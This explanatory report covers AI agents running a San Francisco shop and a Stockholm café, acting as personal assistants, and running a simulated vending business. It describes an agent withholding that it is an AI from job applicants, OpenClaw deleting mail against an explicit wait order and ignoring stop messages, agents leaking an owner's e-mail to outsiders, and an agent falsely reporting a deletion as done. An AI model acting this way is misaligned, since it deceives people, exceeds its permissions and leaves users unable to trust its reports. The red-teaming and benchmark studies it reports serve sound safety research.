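The results are hard to apply elsewhere because of who the customers were. Staff at AI companies know how these models work and enjoy tricking them, and Andon Labs reports several attempts on most days at every deployment. Ordinary office workers would probably ask for fewer tungsten cubes and forge fewer documents, so a normal shop might lose less than the early ones did. The later profits may overstate how well Claude runs a shop, because Anthropic's staff had stopped pressing so hard for discounts. In the same autumn that Anthropic's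 own shops were making steady profits, the newer version ended up giving everything away to a new group of determined customers at the Wall Street Journal.

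## A store and a café where an agent hires the staff

In Anthropic's office shop, Claude took the orders and Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses in which the agent also had to hire people to do the physical work. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Both found staff without much trouble, but they were worse at running a workplace. Luna scheduled no one to work on opening day and lost track of its staff handbook, and Mona ordered eggs although the café had no stove.

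Andon Market opened on 1 April in the Cow Hollow district. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs gave the agent Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and it works through e-mail, a phone line and security cameras. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so the budget couldn't have covered all the rent.

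Mona's café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Mona runs on Google's Gemini. Luna runs on Claude, though its model has changed. SFist (2026) names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model at the opening, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Opus 4.8 in its August report on a dismissal, and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) names Fable 5 for an incident in July.

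### Job advertisements and interviews

Luna started with the brand and the goods. Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson says in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) that the stock had already arrived when Luna decided the shop needed someone there to open each day. Andon Labs' staff filled in at first. Luna then advertised on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to interview.

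The interviews took place over Google Meet with Luna's camera off and lasted five to 15 minutes. Luna did most of the talking, according to RetailWire, and the founders said that AIs are "absolutely terrible at being concise". Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. It also turned down people with very good CVs, including computer science and physics students, because they had never worked in retail. This preference was reasonable for a shop that needs someone to open the door and serve customers, though the founders had expected candidates who understood AI to be good fits.

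The quick offers are harder to defend. An interviewer who does most of the talking in a three-minute interview learns very little about whether the candidate is reliable, and reliability later became the shop's main staffing problem. An offer is also a commitment, and a candidate who accepts it may turn down other work. RetailWire reports that about half of the applicants got an offer, while Leib says a handful did. The shop needed far fewer than ten people. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, and Pirate Wires (2026) reports three employees, at least one of them part-time.

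In Stockholm, Mona also posted the advertisements, read the CVs, interviewed people by phone and made the offers, all on its own, according to Fortune. One of its hires was the barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who appears in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

### When applicants learned that Luna was an AI

Luna's job advertisement didn't mention that an AI ran the store. According to RetailWire, Luna reasoned that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

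Accounts differ on when Luna told applicants that it was an AI. RetailWire says that Luna refused to tell people unless they asked. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, says that Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. Andon Labs, quoted by Leib, says that Luna disclosed its identity "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". This is the best account to use because the company had the logs. It implies that Luna told some applicants at the start and others only if they asked.

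One applicant learned by accident that Luna was an AI. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, the applicant called Luna "ma'am" and apologised for not being able to see her face because her camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. It disclosed this without being asked directly, but only because the applicant mentioned the camera.

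Luna's reasons for not saying in the job advertisement that the manager is an AI were that it might confuse people or put them off. The advertisement could explain this to avoid confusion. People who would be put off have good reason to want to know before they give up an afternoon or another job. They might reasonably decline to work for a manager that watches the shop by camera, or want to know who deals with complaints about that manager.

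The founders told ABC News that they only observed the hiring. They could have added one line to the advertisement and left every other decision to Luna. That would have changed who applied, and Andon Labs would not have learned what Luna does when honesty may deter applicants, but the applicants hadn't agreed to help it find out.

### Rotas, instructions and cameras

Luna got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule anyone to work, according to SFist, citing Business Insider. Luna also understaffed the busy weekend shifts at first, but changed this after discussing it with the team.

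No published account explains why Luna forgot the rota, but one likely reason is that nothing reminded it. When a supplier, painter or applicant replies, the message puts the matter back in the agent's context window. An empty shift generates no message, because employees who aren't on the rota have no reason to write, so the agent or its scaffold has to check for gaps. A few lines of ordinary software could compare the opening hours with the rota and raise an alarm for any hour when no one is scheduled.

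Luna directs the staff through Slack. It sets tasks, comments on sales, asks for photographs of the shop and changes the schedule. The staff, including store lead Felix Johnson, greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

Luna did better with contractors. It found painters on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also arranged rubbish collection and a security system. Contractors are easier to manage than employees, who need direction every day from a manager that remembers what it said last week. A painter already knows how to paint and leaves when the wall is done, so one clear instruction and a payment can be enough.

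Luna could see the shop through cameras, while agents on errands usually have to rely on what people tell them. One day the only employee on duty wrote that they were heading out and would be back soon. Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, and told them to turn round if they had already gone. At 16:10 the front-door camera showed the shop empty, with the door open and the "open" sign lit. Luna could not shut the door, but it recorded the incident in a note addressed to its "Board".

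On another occasion, the same employee asked to go and buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Luna's initial approval had already given the employee a reason to go, though a manager on the premises could at least have asked for the card back.

### Seventeen late arrivals

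The dismissal of this employee is the best-documented case of Luna managing anyone, because Andon Labs published parts of the logs on 14 August 2026. Luna had written a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

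The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, when they were working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused every late arrival. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10.45, Luna told them not to rush because the first hour was always quiet. They clocked in at 11.08.

Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Without it, each message about a late start looked like a small request from someone stuck on the way to work, which called for a friendly answer. Only someone who counted the cases would have seen the problem. The handbook's wording may also have made things worse. It counted unexcused late arrivals, and Luna kept excusing them, so on a strict reading the count might never have reached three.

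Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning, not dismissal yet, because it had no earlier formal step on file. Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record again, concluded that the warnings hadn't helped and recommended dismissing the employee. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, since Luna thought the news should come in a conversation.

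Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* give a different account, in which Luna had spent months issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training. That is hard to reconcile with the logs quoted by Mint, in which Luna wrote that no formal step was on file. People at Andon Labs had probably held the conversations.

If so, Luna contributed less to the dismissal than the headlines about an AI boss suggested. Andon Labs says it had to nudge Luna towards a decision. Luna's first answer was also fairer on the facts it had, because an employee should normally get a warning before losing a job. Luna changed its mind after hearing of earlier conversations, and seems to have taken that information on trust. It came from Luna's employer, but the manager agent in the newsroom trial had accepted forged board minutes in much the same way, and a false statement of this kind could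 get an employee fired.

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models. According to The Star, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and the weaker ones hesitated more. This kind of replay tests whether a model can judge a case it is given, so it doesn't test for Luna's earlier failure to notice that there was a case.

The lost handbook can't be the whole explanation either. In July, an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged it as "no issue". News Anyway places this after the dismissal, when Luna had already found and applied its rules and was running on Fable 5. Either Luna had lost the handbook again, or it tends to excuse people even when it has the rules, as the shopkeeper agents did with discounts. If the scaffold had shown Luna the handbook and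 the running count of late arrivals with each such message, its reply would have shown which explanation was right.

Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna moved faster on the replacement. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment. Because the previous employee had been dismissed for unreliability, Luna should have given the missed interview a lot of weight.

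### Candles, eggs and tomatoes

Visitors to Andon Market noticed the candles first, and Bloomberg Law titled its 2026 article *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. The New York Times, as quoted by RetailOwner, found candles in every shape, size and smell, along with two boxes of a Connect Four imitation and four copies of a book about mushrooms. The front windows were empty and the shop had no sign.

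The variety of candles suggests that Luna repeatedly made a new decision to buy candles. Repeating one order by mistake would have left piles of the same candle. This pattern would be natural if a model decides afresh each day what a boutique in a prosperous district would sell, since each order is sensible alone. To notice the excess, Luna would have had to check the whole stock before ordering. A person walking into the shop would have seen it, along with the bare windows.

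Mona made different purchasing mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' post on the café's first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

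Both orders make sense for cafés in general, since most cafés use eggs, and canned tomatoes keep for years. But Mona needed to know what equipment this café had and what goes into this sandwich. The baristas could have told it in a minute, but it ordered without asking anyone. A rule that the kitchen must confirm any new ingredient would probably have stopped both orders.

### The work left to people

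Petersson speaks of businesses with no human "decision-makers", in Fortune's account. People still had a good deal to do besides serving customers:

- They signed both leases. Leib says the two founders signed for the shop, and lukaspetersson, in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, quotes the company saying that it signed for the café and then gave the space to Mona.
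- Andon Labs obtained the permits for the San Francisco shop. In Stockholm, Mona applied for the food permits itself.
- Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When Luna cancels a shift, people settle what the worker is owed.
- Its team did the shop work until Luna had hired someone, and helped to correct the weekend rota.
- An employee, Leah Stamm, served as Luna's main human contact. A separate monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when it breaks a rule, and staff can then step in on Slack.

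Most of these tasks need a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A more capable model wouldn't change that, because landlords and employees need someone they can sue if rent or wages aren't paid.

The rota corrections are different because Luna was supposed to do that work. They also make Luna's results look better than they were, as human help did at the San Francisco events.

### Sales and losses

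By 23 April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth, according to Leib. Those sales average less than $90 a day, and Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. That estimate seems optimistic, because rent takes about $250 a day and the rest would have to cover the goods and the wages.

The shop's reported loss at that time was about $13,000, which equals the stock bill minus the sales. This may be a coincidence, but if the loss was calculated that way, it excluded rent and wages and counted unsold candles as worth nothing.

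Luna's own account was more optimistic. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under its name, it wrote 13 days in that revenue was growing, though almost any shop can report that in its first two weeks. It also wrote that it had agreed deals with local artists and started a book club. Luna conceded that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it said it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four and a half months after the opening, Stan reported that the shop still hadn't made a profit.

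After five months, the balance had fallen by $38,800, from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews. Five months' rent is $37,500, so if the rent came out of this account, the stock, wages and decoration together cost only $1,300 more than the shop took in. That is hard to believe given how low sales were in April. The balance probably leaves out the rent or the wages, which would make the real loss larger.

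Petersson attributes the losses to Luna's leniency and its lack of business intuition. Leniency towards the staff can't account for much of them. At April's rate of sales, closing for 17 full days would have lost the store about $1,500 in sales, and the employee was only late. The losses more plausibly came from the choice of stock, a high rent and a shopfront that gave passers-by no reason to come in.

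The café sold more in its first weeks. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah in May, reported more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. People buy coffee far more often than candles, so the higher sales are weak evidence that Mona is a better manager than Luna.

In mid-September 2026, Andon Market was still open and unprofitable. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report by the local news site SFGATE of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The café was serving food when a columnist visited in June for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), and in August Pirate Wires listed it among Andon Labs' running experiments.

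### What the workers say

A part-time employee who had worked at Andon Market from the start told Pirate Wires in August that it was the easiest job he had ever had. He called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that Luna wasn't making money.

Ynetnews, by contrast, says that employees described reporting to Luna as "nauseating" and "disgusting". It doesn't name them or say how many there were. The staff has only ever included three or four people, so both accounts may be accurate, but neither shows how people in general would react to such a manager. Someone who needed the job more, or who had a real dispute with Luna, might well be less comfortable working for a non-entity.

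The baristas in Stockholm set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest things Mona had ordered. This suggests that they felt free to mock their manager, which is easier when another company guarantees their wages.

### Who bears the cost of the experiment

Andon Labs argues that agents will soon manage people in many workplaces, so it is better to find the agents' faults now, in a small shop under observation. Petersson told ABC News that the company wants to measure failures that later models should avoid, not to show that AI should run every store. He also expects models to become more ruthless as developers train them to pursue goals, and warns that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

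The trials turned up faults that a test without real staff could easily have missed, because it is hard to script an employee who tries out, day after day, what he can get away with. But Andon Labs gets a great deal of publicity from these businesses, and Barmann doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing. The publicity gives the company a motive to run its trials in public, where more outsiders get involved, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

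Willison objects that suppliers and the police, who handle some business permits in Sweden, had to deal with Mona's mistakes without having agreed to take part. He made the same complaint about the AI Village's e-mails. The burden is heavier here because an order is harder for a supplier to dismiss than a thank-you e-mail is for its recipient to delete.

Andon Labs pays its employees regardless of what the agent decides. It wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now". Fortune reported that the Stockholm café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authority. These protections probably explain why the man in the San Francisco shop was so relaxed about having an AI boss.

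They don't help a supplier, or an applicant who was interviewed for 15 minutes and thought the interviewer was a woman with her camera off. Andon Labs could protect both with little effort by having a person review unusual orders and official applications before they go out, and by stating in every job advertisement that the manager is an AI agent. The review would keep some of the agent's mistakes from reaching the public, but Andon Labs could still record them and learn from them.

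## Personal assistants acting on their users' accounts

Andon Labs has staff and a monitoring program to watch Luna, but a personal assistant usually has only its user to watch it. The assistant works from the user's own mailbox, calendar and accounts, so other people take its messages as coming from the user. OpenClaw, which made this arrangement popular in early 2026, was also the software behind a meetup in Manchester that April. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Willison (2026) dates its first code to 25 November 2025 and reports that by mid-February it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, which people use to bookmark projects or show approval.

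Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenClaw's developers promise it will clear the user's inbox, send e-mails, manage the calendar and check in for flights. Small jobs often go well. A writer for Scientific American forwarded some voice memos to his assistant, which found and installed transcription software and saved the text on his desktop. He then asked it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called while he was finishing his article. He could tell at once that both jobs had worked, but the results of most errands can't be checked that quickly.

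### Buying a car by e-mail

In January 2026, Aaron Stuyvenberg gave his assistant the harder task of negotiating for a car. According to Mason, he told it to look up fair prices on Reddit, ask eight to ten nearby dealers for quotes, and use each quote to bargain with the other dealers. It filled in the forms on the dealers' websites and waited for replies. Reece (2026) quotes Willison as saying that the agent bought the car by negotiating with several dealers over e-mail.

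Agents are better suited to buying a car than to finding a free venue. Dealers want to sell, so they answer, and their quotes are easy to compare. As long as the agent only asks for prices, a clumsy e-mail does the buyer very little harm.

Another developer bought a car in much the same way with Claude Opus 4.6, having found OpenClaw too clunky. According to AI Productivity, he concluded that Claude's e-mails were no better than a person's and that the advantage came from contacting about 20 dealers at once. Most buyers try one or two. Contacting so many took up the time of the dealers who lost the sale. It is unclear how much money the agent saved in either purchase, because nobody knows what the same buyer would have paid after a day on the phone. But the developer's explanation is plausible, and contacting many places at once is something the AI Village's agents failed to do in their venue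 search.

### The deleted e-mail

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, helps make AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw had been sorting a small "toy" inbox for her for weeks without trouble. In February 2026, while it was archiving old mail from other accounts, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware (*AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*).

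The agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of messages. Yue tried to stop it from her phone. According to HackerNoon, she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". None of these worked, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

In a post on X reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explained that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", which made the agent lose her original instruction. She said she had made a "rookie mistake" and become overconfident. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, she said the agent had gained her trust on unimportant mail. But the toy inbox was a poor test of this danger, because a small inbox may never fill the context window.

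Compaction can't explain why the agent also ignored Yue's orders to stop, because she sent them after it happened. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a message that says only "stop". All three of her messages contained more than that word, so the scaffold may have passed them to the model as ordinary text, to be read when it got to them. If so, a user had to know the exact wording to stop the agent immediately by message.

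When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This apology doesn't show that the agent knowingly broke the rule, although LatestLY reports it as an admission of that. Yue's question reminded the agent of the rule, so it could "remember" the rule at that point even if compaction had removed it earlier. Yue herself wasn't certain of the whole cause. She had previously deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

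### How a summary keeps the task and loses the rule

OpenClaw keeps standing instructions and long-term notes in files outside the conversation. A rule in its memory file survives compaction, but Yue had given her rule only in the chat. OpenClaw can also prompt the agent to save important information before the conversation is compacted. This helps only if the agent recognises that a passing remark is important. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file.

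*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete mail. The user asked it to suggest deletions and not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to resume.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. Readers can also use the published counts to compare the summaries that kept the rule with those that lost it.

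| The summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the rule | 75 | 28 (37 per cent) |
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8 per cent) |

The 100 sessions combine 20 random starts with five wordings of the final message, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests. Still, the difference is large, and Yue's explanation fits it well. In one session, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam e-mails. The agent then deleted ten, which was reasonable given that summary.

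A summary tends to favour the task because the agent needs it to continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that rules get dropped because the agent needs them only to continue correctly. They examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 6 per cent of the instructions on what to build, about 36 per cent of those on how to work, and about 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone.

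An agent that forgets its task can look at its files or the mailbox it was sorting, but a mailbox full of old newsletters contains no record of an instruction to wait. Rereading its summary won't help the agent notice the omission either, because such errors can't be detected from the compacted text alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026).

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the previous one. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth, even though the scaffold's prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 of the three.

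Overall, 81 per cent of the instructions survived in the study of coding sessions, but only 17 per cent did when Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations. They used mostly smaller models and usually put the rule at the very start of 100,000 tokens of other material. In one set of shorter conversations, of about 10,000 tokens, up to roughly 90 per cent of the rules survived, which may help explain why Yue had no trouble with a small inbox.

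Wang and colleagues propose keeping a separate list of rules. A small model reads each message from the user and copies any lasting instruction to the list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. This kept more than 90 per cent of the rules. But an agent can still break a rule that is in its context. When the researchers repeated the order to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 of the 100 sessions. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a car rental software company's database, then quoted the written rule that forbade such actions.

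Read-only access would have been safer for Yue's request, because an agent can suggest deletions without having permission to delete. Even if the agent had forgotten her instruction, the mail would have stayed where it was.

### Instructions that survive and still go wrong

Besides losing an instruction, an agent can misread one that is still in its context window word for word. It can let a later message override the instruction, take it too literally, or choose the wrong one of two meanings.

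Wang and colleagues' experiment contains a likely example of an override. In the two sessions where the summary kept the rule but the agent deleted mail anyway, the user's last message was to continue. A person would take "continue" to mean "keep making suggestions", but the agent may have taken it as the approval it was waiting for. A user can reduce this risk by telling the agent to accept approval only in a form that nobody types by accident, such as the number of messages to delete.

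Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report examples of the other two kinds in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents with e-mail accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, the researchers planted invented personal details in the mailbox of an agent's owner. Someone other than the owner asked the agent for the social security number in one of the e-mails, and it refused. When the person asked for the whole e-mail instead, the agent sent it, including the number. The agent took the second request literally and didn't consider what the e-mail contained. More basically, it shouldn't have been sending its owner's mail to this person at all.

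Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, e-mailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the e-mail, but "delete" could mean removing the message from Ash's own machine or from the mail provider's server, and only the second would have protected the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After asking Natalie twice for confirmation, it wiped its local e-mail set-up.

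Ash asked before acting, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account. The owner had to reinstall software that had taken a lot of work to set up.

### Saying that the work is done

Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the e-mail still there. Ash had removed its own access to the message, which from its side looked much like deleting it, and had lost its only ready way to check. The next day, it published a post about the episode titled "Nuclear options work", passing the false report on to other readers as advice.

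Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in several of their 11 main cases, where an agent reported success while the state of the system contradicted it. These reports are harder to catch than the AI Village's invented mailing list because the agent has usually done something real. Ash ran a command that worked, then described the result it had been asked for instead of the one it got. A user who reads only the chat cannot tell the two results apart.

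The agents also had trouble with jobs that needed attention later. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, or at a set time for a particular task. Both features were faulty during the study, and scheduled tasks often didn't run. A later version fixed some of this, but the agents still didn't use the checklist to pursue a goal over several days unless told to. They tended to wait for detailed instructions, though there were exceptions, including an agent that spent hours working through the obstacles to setting up an e-mail service.

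### A village with 239 assistants

In June 2026, Edge City, which organises temporary communities, and the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, offered a personal agent to everyone staying more than a day at a month-long village in Northern California. The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents and 4,866 messages from residents, or about 20 messages per agent. The agents ran on Hermes, an open-source scaffold similar to OpenClaw, and residents messaged them on Telegram.

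People mostly began with practical questions, such as where dinner was, which talks suited them or whether they had signed up for something. In a demonstration, Timour, one of the organisers, asked his agent about sessions on AI. It searched the live calendar, suggested three and booked him into one. It later reminded him of a talk he had wanted to attend but had forgotten. Booking a session was a very easy errand because the calendar was up to date, the agent could change it directly, and a mistaken booking did no harm.

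The agents also arranged introductions. Residents told them about 505 wishes, such as finding a co-founder or selling a spare bottle of milk, and the agents negotiated with one another over possible matches. Of 9,688 potential connections, the agents proposed 572 to the people involved, and 147 led to a conversation. For accepted matches, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, while the two people took 20 hours to agree. Finding matches took so little effort that people's time became the limit. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same resident to ask for a meeting, and scheduling the meetings became a chore.

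The first failures came during setup. Dozens of residents overloaded the hosting system by trying to create agents at the same workshop, and Timour's live setup failed on stage. One early tester praised the smooth installation, but reported a few messages later that the agent had made up its summary of the tester. Other agents credited their users with ideas those users had never had. Such errors matter more when an agent introduces its user to someone else, because that person has no reason to doubt the description.

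The agents also used up the credits they shared for running the models. They processed 17.5 billion tokens, about 3.6 million for every message a resident sent. Some of this comes from the scaffold resending the conversation at each step, but background work such as the 11,593 negotiations probably adds a lot too. So a personal agent can run up a bill even without a payment card. In a Hacker News thread that KuzeyAbi (2026) started to share OpenClaw, *Clawdbot*, an anonymous commenter claimed to have spent more than $300 in two days on "fairly basic tasks".

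Residents created 82 AI personas with their own values and speaking styles, which judged 35 proposals and divided $10,000 from a community fund. The funded items included printer filament, a sauna and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. One owner said the persona had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The residents didn't confirm the final allocation before it was recorded, and two owners' accounts are weak evidence that the other 80 personas represented their owners well. The Cosmos Institute concludes that such votes need approval from the people the personas represent.

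The trial's organisers wrote this account, and their figures measure activity more than benefit. An accepted introduction means that two people started chatting, but they may have met anyway. The village also attracted unusually many people who build software, some of whom extended the agents themselves, so a less technical group would probably have needed more help.

### Why published cases can't show how often agents fail

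Yue's case became famous largely because of her job, and the same loss might have drawn little attention if it had happened to someone in another profession. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), collects incidents automatically from news sources, so it misses events that no journalist covers. The many articles about Yue add little to one another because nearly all of them draw on her own posts.

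Reports of successes are similarly selective. People write about the agent that haggled with ten dealers but seldom about one that got no replies. Small failures, such as a reminder that never came, may go unreported because the user never notices them. Nobody knows how many errands OpenClaw has attempted, and GitHub stars don't measure how many people use it, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known failures.

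The village had a known number of agents, but its organisers didn't publish a count of errors. Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They invited people to break the agents, and one success was enough to prove that a weakness existed. The 30 deletions in 100 sessions do give a rate, but only for one model on one task after a compaction that the researchers arranged, so it is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary user with a newer model.

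A published case can show that a failure happens and suggest how. Yue's account became much stronger evidence about the cause after Wang and colleagues reproduced the failure and compared sessions with and without the rule. Most users' reports are never tested this way, and the explanations in them often come from the agent itself.

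## Simulated businesses and office tasks

Simulations can supply failure rates, which users' reports can't, because researchers run the same job several times and count every result. The best-known simulated business is Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, a month before Claude began running the office shop in San Francisco.

### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a language model can stay on course for months while running a simulated vending machine, so each part of the job is deliberately easy. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it can't pay for ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends.

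The agent can send and read e-mail, search the web, look up what is in storage and check its balance. For physical work, it writes instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human helper and can fill the machine, empty the cash box and change prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether it has mail. Its context window holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes elsewhere.

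The suppliers are real wholesalers, but their replies are simulated. When the agent e-mails a wholesaler's real address, the program looks up facts about the firm and GPT-4o writes a reply. An order must include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The agent gets an e-mail when the goods reach storage a few days later.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to the price. Suppose a drink sells eight units a day at its reference price of $2, and sales fall by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price. At $2.50, which is 25 per cent higher, sales fall by 37.5 per cent to five a day, and daily revenue falls from $16 to $12.50. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety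 of products on offer, and adds random noise.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours of real time. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model ran five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the agent's job through a chat window for five hours.

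| | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than two and a half times the person's net worth. In its best run it tracked the stock of each product, worked out average daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. But only three of its five runs made a gain, and in at least one it sold nothing. The average is a poor guide for someone who hires an agent to run one machine, because they get only one run. The person also made only one attempt but, when asked, thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the job.

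The scoring makes both good and bad runs look better than they were. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In Sonnet's highest-scoring run, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in storage. The score counts that growing stock at cost, though a real shopkeeper might never sell it. Bad runs look better because an agent that does nothing loses only the $2 daily fee. Sonnet's worst result is only $24, or 12 days' fees, below its starting money.

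### Orders that hadn't arrived

Most of the collapses began with a delivery. When the agent places an order, it gets a confirmation with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods are in storage and tells its helper to fill the machine. If the delivery comes later in the day, the helper reports an error. The agent still assumes the goods have arrived and looks for another explanation. It could solve the problem by checking storage again that evening or waiting for the e-mail that announces the delivery.

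In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent never recovered from this mistake. It also misread the bankruptcy rule, believing that ten days without sales meant bankruptcy. It wrote to a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When its account kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. The scaffold repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission, and it replied that there was no longer a business to run.

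Other models failed in different ways after forming the same false belief. o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem, and later began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them in the required format. It did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. It threatened legal action every day, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

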